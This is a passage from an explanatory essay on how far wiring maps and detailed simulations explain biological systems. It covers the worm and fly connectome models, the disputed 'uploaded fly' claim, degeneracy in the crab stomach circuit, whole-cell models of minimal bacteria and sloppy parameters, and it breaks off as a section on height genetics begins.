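John White and colleagues (1986) published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. *C. elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, and its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. White's team traced them through electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm. Most of the connections are chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and the rest are direct electrical links called gap junctions. Every worm has the same neurons, so biologists could name each one, and the connections vary little between worms. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), the original reconstruction left a major gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord.

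A wiring map shows the routes that signals could take. To find out which signals get through, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, switched on one neuron at a time and recorded the others in the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, shone the light on one neuron for a fraction of a second, and moved on to another after 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head.

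In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Some of the other pairs may also communicate, because Randi and colleagues used a separate test to establish that a pair does not, and many pairs passed neither test. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large share of the directly connected pairs passed the test for no communication.

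A signal can reach a neuron by many routes at once, so counting the synapses between two neurons is not a fair way to predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the connection strengths from the wiring map, estimated from gene expression which connections excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then compared the simulated responses with the measured ones by the usual measure of fit:

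R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the measured response for pair i, ŷᵢ is the predicted response, converted from voltage to brightness by a single scaling factor, and ȳ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The predictions from the wiring scored below 0. Pairs with a large predicted response still tended to have a larger measured one, but some pairs with almost no predicted response responded strongly.

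Wrong guesses about strength and sign might explain the mismatch. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY through one transmitter, but excites it through another kind of signal. Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements by computer, allowing only connections that are on the map. The fit improved but remained poor.

They next looked for signals that bypass the synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell that has the right receptor. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* have trouble releasing them. In 18 such worms the measurements agreed better with the wiring, though still poorly. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of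 neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) that, according to the wiring, should not have responded. In the mutants these responses were weak or absent. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

A search through all the pairs of neurons found 53 that communicate in normal worms but reliably fail to do so in the mutants. Randi and colleagues regard 53 as a lower bound. These signals were about as fast as the others, so peptides do more in the worm than slowly adjust its overall state. The fit was still poor in the mutants, so signals that bypass the wiring are only part of the reason why the wiring predicts responses badly. The simulation's assumptions may also contribute, as may the condition of the worms, which crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second after the genetic engineering and drug treatment, compared with 0.15 for normal ones. Responses also varied from trial to trial, sometimes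 even in sign.

The measured responses were the best predictor of which neurons are active together when nobody is stimulating them, better than both synapse counts and the simulation built from the wiring. But the atlas is a long table of effects, so it improves prediction without making the mechanism any clearer.

Forty years after White's map, nobody has yet published a simulation that produces the worm's full range of behaviour from its wiring. Existing simulations reproduce parts of its nervous system or particular behaviours. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrative Data-Driven Model Simulating C. elegans Brain, Body and Environment Interactions*, joined a detailed model of the nervous system to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards an attractive stimulus as real worms do. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December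 2025, covers only a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Without input, its simulated neurons settled into a state that favours forward movement. The study also compared their responses to stimulation with those in Randi's atlas.

### Feeding and grooming in a simulated fly

The FlyWire Consortium completed the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain in 2023 and published it the following year. It has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synaptic connections. Software traced the neurons through the microscope images, and people then corrected the tracing, which took 33 person-years according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

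Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a simulation with as few additions as possible. They treated all 127,400 neurons in their version of the map as identical "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. The voltage vᵢ of neuron i follows two equations:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀))/T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ

V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and gᵢ is the input that the neuron has recently received. Without input, the voltage leaks back to rest over a time T of 20 milliseconds. The input fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, gᵢ rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. When vᵢ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i fires and returns to rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses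 have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues took all these numbers except the 0.275, their one free parameter, from earlier work on flies. They used a separate program's predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger, and its neurons fire only when something drives them.

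A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the activity spread to MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled among the connections. At the highest rate of stimulation, 455 neurons responded. The team activated and silenced the most responsive ones in turn, and found that 47 could each activate MN9 alone and that 14 of these were necessary for MN9 to respond.

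They tested the predictions in living flies, using light to switch particular cell types on or off. In the largest test they activated 106 cell types. The model had predicted that 11 would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too. The model's predictions were therefore 95 per cent correct, but predicting "no" for all 106 would have been 87 per cent correct, because only 14 cell types lifted it. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Without the largest test the figure falls to 84 per cent, which is probably the better guide to the model's accuracy.

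Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, activating these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to override a strong sugar signal. As predicted, activating them in real flies made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but had no such effect with a strong one.

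The model also did well on grooming. Flies clean their antennae when something disturbs the sensory neurons at the base. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a cell that can trigger the cleaning. JO-CE has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F has 78, so one would expect both to activate it. In the simulation only JO-CE did, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Shiu and colleagues traced the difference to three inhibitory neurons that receive input from JO-F and also connect to aBN1. When they silenced these three in the simulation, JO-F activated aBN1 too. They have not yet tried this in flies, but it is a short explanation that one would not have reached from the wiring map alone.

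Two of the simulation's failures suggest what it leaves out. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The simulation can't reproduce this because that cell is already silent in it. A second cell type, Usnea, matters a great deal to feeding in real flies but not in the simulation. When the team blocked, only in Usnea cells, a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, feeding suffered as if they had silenced the cells. Usnea therefore probably depends on neuropeptides, which also made predictions fail in the worm.

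### Motion vision, from wiring and a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead set the missing quantities by training an artificial network, wired like the fly's motion-sensing pathways, to detect motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in a honeycomb of 721 columns that copies the layout of the fly's eye. They assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, with one scaling factor for each pair of types. These assumptions reduced the unknown numbers from more than a million to 734. They trained the network on film clips, adjusting these numbers until a small decoding network could work out from the main network's activity how each part of the image was moving.

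They trained 50 such networks from different starting values, without using any recordings of neural activity, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists had established the preference of 32 of the modelled cell types, and the typical prediction across the ten networks was right for all 32. The best network was right for 30. The networks also reproduced the best-known finding in the field, that cells called T4 and T5 are the first to respond selectively to the direction of motion.

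Lappalainen and colleagues tested what the model's predictions depended on. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted brightness preferences well, so most of that result came from the wiring and the known signs of the connections. But these networks predicted direction preferences poorly. Networks with only the connections between cell types, and no detail about individual cells, did badly even after training, so the model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task to predict direction.

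Even the two together did not single out one mechanism. In real flies, T4c, a type of T4 cell, responds to upward motion. In some of the 50 networks it responded to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in the rest to no particular direction. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the networks with the wrong direction were only 0.4 per cent worse than those with the right one. In the networks with the wrong direction, two of the cells that feed T4c, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for bright and dark. An experimenter who measures T4c can therefore rule out those networks and also determine which of Mi4 and Mi9 prefers bright and which prefers dark.

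How well wiring predicts neurons' activity also depends on how many of the possible connections exist. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then used only their wiring to build new networks and trained those on the same task. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the typical correlation between the activity of matching neurons in the original and new networks was 0.85. At 80 per cent, it fell to 0.38. When the researchers also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

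Later comparisons have been less favorable to such models. In a 2025 preprint, Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier compared connectome-based predictions with recordings from the medulla, a part of the fly's visual system with at least 100 cell types. The recordings showed no relation between a neuron's size and how much of the visual field it responds to, although many models assume that large neurons respond to large parts of it. Cell types with partly similar wiring did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such simulations can sketch what a region does, much as a pointillist painting makes sense from a distance, but that some papers have tried to interpret every dot.

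### Claims of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in* noted that the brain model Eon released was based on the one Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024. (Philip Shiu now works at Eon.)

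Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project as combining published parts: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a handful, such as two for steering and one for forward speed. The team set by hand how much each affected the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. The visual model had so little influence on behaviour that Eon calls it "decorative". The wiring may therefore have helped determine when the simulated fly cleaned itself or ate, but it did not produce the leg movements that made the video lifelike.

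Specialists objected to the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to use the word without very good evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model reproduced known patterns of brain activity, such as those in the ring of neurons that tracks which way a fly is facing. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed criteria for success before anyone claims an upload.

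The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues responded. They connected a simulated *worm* nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who led the work on motion vision, said that a random network might do as well in Eon's system. Eon's system differs from Brunton's in that Eon describes hand-chosen links and ready-made controllers rather than a translator trained on the brain model's output. But in both cases a separately trained component can make the fly walk well whatever brain is attached. Shiu and colleagues had ruled out this kind of explanation for feeding by shuffling the connection strengths, but Eon's account reports no such test for walking. Shiu told The Transmitter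 that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

In September 2026 the research centre HHMI Janelia, with help from Google, released a map of a male fly's central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Within days hobbyists had connected it to video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others. The map of the nerve cord should eventually let researchers replace hand-made links like Eon's with real wiring,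 but Mineault considers a complete loop through an intact connectome an open research problem.

### The crab's stomach rhythm and degeneracy

A cluster of about thirty neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the stomach muscles that a crab uses to grind and filter its food. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in turn. A pacemaker neuron electrically coupled to PD starts each cycle. While the pacemaker and PD are firing, they inhibit LP and PY. When they stop, LP recovers first and fires, and then PY recovers, fires and ends LP's burst. The pacemaker's next burst silences both LP and PY.

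This short account is good as far as it goes, but it gives no values for the cells' properties or the strengths of the synapses, and many different sets of values produce the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, using a model with three cells, PD (including the pacemaker), LP and PY, and seven inhibitory synapses. They made several versions of each cell, which differed in how readily various ions flow through its membrane, and gave each synapse several possible strengths. Then they simulated every combination, more than 20 million circuits in all. The cells fired in the right order in about a fifth of the circuits. About 2 per cent of all the circuits, more than 400,000, also matched recordings from real animals in details such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A given synapse could be weak in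 one of these matching circuits and strong in another.

Biologists call this *degeneracy*, meaning that many different settings of the parts produce the same behaviour. Later models show it too. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) collected simplified model circuits that all produced bursts in the same order with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still varied over more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

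Degeneracy causes problems for the very common practice in biology of measuring many animals and building a model from the averages. Suppose a cell works only if the product of two of its properties, a and b, is close to 1. One animal has a = 4 and b = 0.25, another has a = 0.25 and b = 4, and both are healthy. Averaging them gives a = b = 2.125, with a product of about 4.5, so a cell with the average values fails. This happens because the working combinations of a and b lie along a curve, and the average of two points on a curve usually lies off it.

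In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman, Abbott and Marder (2002) varied five properties of a model neuron at random and kept the versions that fired exactly one spike in each burst. When they averaged the settings of these versions, the resulting neuron fired three spikes per burst. Averaging can fail in the same way for a whole circuit, because its parts also compensate for one another. To avoid this, an experimenter has to measure several properties in the same animal to learn how they vary together.

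*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* explored 31 parameters of the crab circuit and found that very different working settings can be connected by a continuous path that preserves the rhythm. A small step off this path can destroy the rhythm. An animal's parameters could therefore drift far from their starting values without disrupting the rhythm, provided that they change together.

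These differences hardly matter for explaining the rhythm of an undisturbed circuit, but they do matter when an experimenter intervenes. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that circuits which look identical may respond differently to the same disturbance, such as a current injected into one cell. The account of the pacemaker and its followers fits all of these circuits, but a pharmacologist can't use it to predict what a drug will do to a particular crab.

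### How far wiring goes

The fly model's 91 per cent and the worm model's R² below zero are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about circuits that run from a few sense organs to a few output neurons, and they did not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head. A fly model would probably do much worse on that test, and a worm model would do better if it only had to pick out the pairs of neurons with strong responses.

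The wiring map has worked well in the fly partly because the behaviours studied suit it. Tasting sugar and cleaning an antenna are quick reactions to a definite stimulus, with a fairly short route from sense organ to motor command. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* offers a possible reason why such routes can be studied separately. In its analysis of the wiring, small groups of neurons act largely independently, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If that holds in living flies, parts of the brain are close to what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable. But the result depends on a simple model of how neurons interact, and it needs testing by stimulating real neurons, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm.

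For behaviour that depends on an animal's state or history, the pessimists have the better case. Eve Marder, who has long studied the crab circuit, notes in The Transmitter that fly connectomes still omit electrical synapses, which may provide many parallel routes for signals. Adriane Otopalik, a former member of her laboratory, objects that a connectome records a single moment, so it omits how connections change with experience. These gaps are hard to fill by fitting a model to behaviour, because degeneracy allows many wrong settings to fit as well as the right ones.

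Researchers who study artificial networks know all the connection strengths, so they do not face these gaps, but they still face degeneracy. Lappalainen's 50 networks had the same wiring and nearly the same scores, yet some detected motion the wrong way round, so an explanation of one would have been false of another. An explanation of one trained network may also fail for another trained on the same task, even if both behave almost identically in every test.

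The best evidence for Seung's side of the argument is that some predictions came before the experiments, as with the Ir94e taste neurons. In motion vision, most of the results had already been published when the models reproduced them. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, has since inferred from wiring alone that six little-studied cell types in the fly's visual system help it see shapes by responding to the orientation of lines and edges. Recordings from those cells would be a harder test than reproducing more known results.

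## A bacterium simulated gene by gene

The simulations of the worm and the fly lacked many numbers that nobody has measured. Biologists have a better chance of filling such gaps in a bacterium, because some bacteria live on a few hundred genes and biochemists have studied similar genes for decades. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) simulated the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a 525-gene parasite of the human urinary and genital tracts. Other researchers have since removed almost half the genes of a related bacterium and simulated a close relative of the reduced cell.

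### Twenty-eight submodels and a shared state

Karr and colleagues divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as copying DNA, making proteins and dividing, and wrote a separate submodel for each. The submodels use different mathematics. In those for the decay of RNA and proteins, molecules break down at random, with a certain probability per second. The one for metabolism uses flux-balance analysis, which in its standard form searches for the reaction rates v that make growth as fast as possible under two conditions:

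Sv = 0 and 0 ≤ vⱼ ≤ eⱼkⱼ

The table S lists how many molecules of each substance every reaction makes or uses, so the first condition means the cell uses up each substance as fast as it makes it. The second condition limits the speed of reaction j, where eⱼ is the amount of the enzyme (the protein that speeds up the reaction) and kⱼ is the number of reactions one enzyme molecule can carry out per second.

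The submodels interact through sixteen shared variables, including the number of molecules of each kind and the size and shape of the cell. The simulation advances in one-second steps, thousands of them, until the cell divides. At the start of each step, the program divides the shared supplies among the submodels. Each submodel then runs by itself, using the values the others produced in the previous step, and the program updates the shared variables. The method assumes that the processes hardly affect one another within a second, much as the rooms in Herbert Simon's example are almost independent in the short run.

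The model contains more than 1,900 measured parameters from over 900 publications. Many of the data come from other species, because *M. genitalium* is difficult to work with. Some measurements contradicted each other. For example, the published figure for the DNA in one cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome. Karr and colleagues reconciled such values, adjusted the submodels until they were consistent, and confirmed that the simulated cells doubled about as fast as real ones.

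The researchers then compared the model with data they had not used to build it. In one recent survey of *Escherichia coli*, a much better-studied bacterium, 70 per cent of the measured concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of the model's values. This is a loose test, and it used measurements from a different species.

### Deleted genes and wrong predictions

Karr and colleagues next deleted each gene in turn, in about 3,000 simulations. The model predicted that 284 genes are essential and 117 are not. The other 124 genes are in neither group, probably because too little is known about them to give them a role in the model. The predictions agreed with an earlier experiment on real cells 79 per cent of the time.

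The model's overall score is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the genes are essential. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 370 essential genes in *M. genitalium*, which has 476 genes for proteins. Calling every one of those genes essential would be right about 78 per cent of the time, though that figure and the model's score may not cover the same genes. The model's predictions were much better than chance, but its overall score is a poor guide to how much of the cell's biology it gets right.

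The simulations are more useful for finding out why a deletion kills the cell. Without some metabolic genes, the simulated cell could not make any of its main components. Without certain others, it grew almost normally at first, then slowed as some protein ran low, which in some cases took more than one generation. An experiment that records only whether a colony grows would miss this difference.

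Some of the wrong predictions were useful too. The model predicted that cells without the gene *lpdA* would die, but the earlier experiment had found the gene non-essential. When Karr and colleagues measured these cells again, one method detected no growth and another indicated growth about 40 per cent below normal. So the cells survive without *lpdA*, but with a severe growth defect that the earlier yes-or-no result did not show. Karr and colleagues then looked for a protein that might partly replace the missing one, and found that a known enzyme, Nox, has a similar sequence. In the model, Nox would need to work at only about 5 per cent of its maximum rate to account for the measured growth.

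Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues (2013), in *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, extended the comparison to all 86 viable strains with a measurable growth rate. Simulation and experiment agreed statistically for 84 per cent of them. But they point out that assuming every strain grows at the normal rate would have been right for 94 per cent, so they concentrated on the strains the model got wrong.

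In three of these strains, the model already included another enzyme that could take over from the missing one. Sanghvi and colleagues suspected that the model had the wrong speeds for these backup enzymes, since the values came from other species. They calculated which speeds would reproduce the measured growth, then made the enzymes in *E. coli* and measured their speeds. The new measurements differed from the old values by one to four orders of magnitude and agreed well with the predictions.

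Some of the three predictions were stricter than others. For the enzyme Tdk, the predicted and measured values entered in the model were both 0.215 reactions per second. For Pdp, the model gave a lower limit but no upper one, so the measured 78.1 could hardly have been too high. For GlpK, the model predicted 0.46 and the measurement was 0.80, yet the predicted value reproduced the cell's growth better. The lower value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of glycerol inside the cell.

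### A living cell with 473 genes

There would be less to explain in a cell that had only the genes it needs. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built the chromosome of another mycoplasma, *M. mycoides*, from synthetic DNA and transplanted it into a related cell. The resulting organism, JCVI-syn1.0, had 901 genes. Clyde Hutchison and colleagues then tried to remove every gene the organism could do without, and published the result in 2016.

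*Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that researchers first designed a small genome from existing knowledge of what each gene does, but it did not produce a living cell. They then used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a chromosome and usually disable the gene they land in. In the cells that survived, transposons had often disrupted 432 of the genes but never 240 others, which the cell presumably can't live without. Losing any of the remaining 229 slowed growth to some degree.

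Even this information was not enough to design a working genome. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* recounts that deleting all the apparently non-essential genes together also gave a genome that could not support life. Two genes may do the same job, so the cell survives losing either one but not both. Hutchison's team therefore had to keep some genes that the cell could lose individually. Their final version, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, 438 of them for proteins. It grows in a rich medium but takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the original.

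Hutchison and colleagues assembled a working genome of 473 genes from synthetic DNA. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that 149 of those genes, almost a third, had no specific known function when they published the genome. For 79 of the 149, biologists could not suggest even a broad functional category.

The list has since become shorter. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) looked for missing functions as an engineer would and proposed several. Some of the unexplained genes probably neutralise harmful by-products or remove damaged proteins, jobs that biologists had initially overlooked. In August 2026, Mushegian and colleagues put the share of genes with no known function at about 15 per cent. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 unexplained proteins with those of known proteins, and suggested a molecular function for about a quarter of them. One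 looks like a transporter and might import a sugar that the cell can process but has no other known way to take up.

Nobody has yet tested these suggestions in the laboratory, and a resemblance can be misleading. One essential protein resembles a known enzyme but has different amino acids at all four positions that the enzyme needs to work, so it probably has some other function, which is still unknown.

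### Simulations of the minimal cell

Most simulations use JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version with 493 genes that grows faster and has a more regular shape. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled more than 7,200 reactions in three dimensions. Simulating 20 minutes of a cell's life took eight to ten hours of computing, so they ran only eight cells for that long. To cover the full cell cycle, they used a simpler model that treats the cell's contents as evenly mixed. Of 207 cells simulated this way, 33 ran out of a substance they need to break down sugar. The three-dimensional runs gave reasonable lifetimes for messenger RNA, the working copies of genes from which the cell makes proteins. Their half-life averaged about two minutes, as in a related species.

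In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the cell's whole life cycle in three dimensions, including its division in two. Their model reproduces the measured doubling time, the lifetimes of messenger RNA and the number of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. According to R&D World's *Scientists simulate the entire life cycle of a minimal cell in 3D*, a run took six days of computing, and the average length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one.

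Some of this agreement may come from the data used to build the model, since Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cells grow. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* raises a similar problem with two spatial models of synthetic mycoplasma cells. In both, the modellers placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them and fitted the chromosome into the remaining space, so the chromosome had to spread through the whole cell, whatever causes it to do so in real cells.

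The genes of unknown function are a more basic problem. When Thornburg and colleagues built the 2022 model, 87 of syn3A's 452 proteins had no clear function. The simulated cell makes these proteins and uses energy to do so, but the modellers can't simulate what the proteins do because nobody knows. They also included some reactions that the cell seems to need, and assumed that unidentified proteins carry them out. If a real cell dies without one of the unknown proteins, but the simulated cell thrives even though that protein does nothing in it, the simulation must be missing something the real cell needs, even if its doubling time matches the real one.

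### Sloppy models

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* (2007) offers a possible explanation for why these simulations work even though so many of their parameters are borrowed or wrong. In 17 published models of biochemical systems, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues found that the data fix a few combinations of parameters tightly and leave the rest almost free. They call such models *sloppy*.

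In the simplest case, the output depends only on a product, as the speed limit in flux-balance analysis does. Suppose a cell has a copies of an enzyme, each of which carries out b reactions per second, so that the total rate is

y = a × b

With a = 100 and b = 20, the rate is 100 × 20, or 2,000 reactions per second. Doubling a and halving b gives 200 × 10, which is also 2,000. Measuring the rate, however precisely, determines only the product ab and does not constrain the ratio a/b.

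Usually the data constrain the other combinations a little. Suppose a second experiment measures a × b^1.1, with the same percentage error. On a logarithmic scale, the two measurements respond to changes in a and b in the proportions (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Summing the products of these sensitivities over both measurements gives a matrix with the rows (2, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.21). Its eigenvalues, about 4.2 and 0.0024, show how strongly the data constrain two independent combinations of a and b. The uncertainty of each combination is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so the data fix one combination, roughly the product, 42 times more precisely than the other, roughly the ratio. In the 17 biochemical models, the eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten, and the combinations usually did not correspond to single parameters.

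A sloppy model can predict well even if many of its parameters are wrong. For example, one version of a cell might have 100 enzyme molecules that each work at a rate of 20, and another might have 200 that each work at a rate of 10, so both have a total rate of 2,000. If a drug destroys half the molecules in each, both rates fall to 1,000. But if an experimenter adds 100 molecules to each, the first rate rises to 200 × 20 = 4,000 and the second only to 300 × 10 = 3,000. Circuits that produce the same stomach rhythm in crabs can also respond differently to the same change.

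Gutenkunst and colleagues also argue that measuring parameters one by one is an inefficient way to improve such a model. Even if a is known exactly, a tenfold error in b could make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of ten. Measuring the rate itself gives a good prediction even if both a and b remain unknown. However, how sloppy a model is depends on the data. If experimenters isolate and measure every part, no combination of parameters remains free.

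The whole-cell model came five years later and is not among their 17 models, but its wrong enzyme speeds fit the pattern. Normal growth depends little on Tdk's speed as long as the enzyme is not too slow, so the model predicted normal growth well even with a speed that was far too high. When Karr and colleagues deleted *thyA*, the gene whose job Tdk can take over, growth came to depend on Tdk's speed, and the data set an upper limit on it as well as a lower one.

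Modellers can sometimes replace a sloppy model with a smaller one. If they need only the rate y, they can replace a and b with a single number c = ab and lose nothing. Gutenkunst and colleagues were looking for changes of variables that would simplify larger models in this way. Larger models are harder to simplify because a poorly determined combination may involve many parameters, so modellers can't just delete the ones they are unsure of. The smaller model is coarse-grained, like the gas law, so a researcher who wants to change a without changing b still needs the larger one.

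### Simulating and explaining

The code of the *M. genitalium* model runs to almost 3,000 pages, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*. Each rule has a biological justification, but *Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output* warns that so many parameters interact that the model "has to be treated as a black box". Its users have to study it much as they would a real cell, by deleting genes and looking for patterns in the results.

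The model is also too slow to test exhaustively. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that simulating one cell takes about a day on one processor core. On the 128-core cluster that Karr and colleagues used, changing each of the 1,900 parameters once would take 15 days, and changing every pair would take about 39 years.

Still, a simulated cell is convenient to experiment on because a researcher can follow every molecule in it at once. In their simulation, Karr and colleagues counted more than 30,000 collisions per cell cycle between proteins attached to the chromosome. Nobody can yet observe all these collisions in a living cell, so the count is valuable, but nobody can check it directly.

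The simulated processes also used only 44.3 per cent of the energy that growing cells have been observed to produce, according to a caption. The main text instead gives 44 per cent as the share unaccounted for. Real cells may waste the remaining energy or spend it on maintenance, or the model may omit processes that use it. Researchers need other evidence to find out where it goes.

In one case, Karr and colleagues did get a short account out of the simulation. The time before a cell began copying its DNA varied by 64 per cent between cells, and the time it spent copying varied by 38 per cent, but the whole cycle varied by only 9 per cent. Copying can't begin until enough molecules of a protein called DnaA have gathered at the starting point, which happens partly by chance. Meanwhile the cell goes on making the building blocks of DNA, so a cell that starts late has a larger stock and copies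 faster until the stock runs out, which makes up for much of the delay. This explanation is easy to remember, and it predicts that cells with a smaller stock would not catch up so well. Karr and colleagues had to notice the pattern and trace its cause themselves, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis about real cells.

Researchers have also used the newer simulation to build a smaller model. To study how the two copies of syn3A's chromosome separate, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses the average timing from 50 runs of the full simulation, in which copying lasts from minute 5 to minute 50. A short calculation gives about the same duration. The chromosome has about 543,000 base pairs, and two copying machines start at the same point and move in opposite directions at 100 base pairs per second, so each copies its half in about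 45 minutes. At the same speed, a chromosome twice as long would take about 90 minutes, but a researcher would need the full simulation to find out whether a cell could make building blocks fast enough to keep up that speed.

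## Human height and the many small genetic effects behind it

Biologists still don't know what all 473 genes in the minimal cell do. A person has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody can simulate how they produce a body of a particular height. Geneticists have instead looked for differences in DNA that go with differences in height. Height suits this approach because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, twin studies attribute about 80 per cent of the variation in height to genetic differences.

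### How an association study works

At millions of positions in the genome, some people have one chemical letter of DNA and others have a different one. Geneticists call such a position a variant. Chromosomes come in pairs, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter. A genome-wide association study tests very many variants without assuming which ones matter.

The first steps, as *Polygenic Risk Scores in Dilated Cardiomyopathy* describes them, are to recruit a sample of people and read between 200,000 and 700,000 variants in each with a DNA chip. Neighbouring variants usually pass together from parent to child, so a program can infer many of the unread ones by comparison with people whose DNA is known in more detail. After discarding unreliable data, the researchers fit an equation for each variant separately:

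yᵢ = μ + βxᵢ + cᵢ + eᵢ

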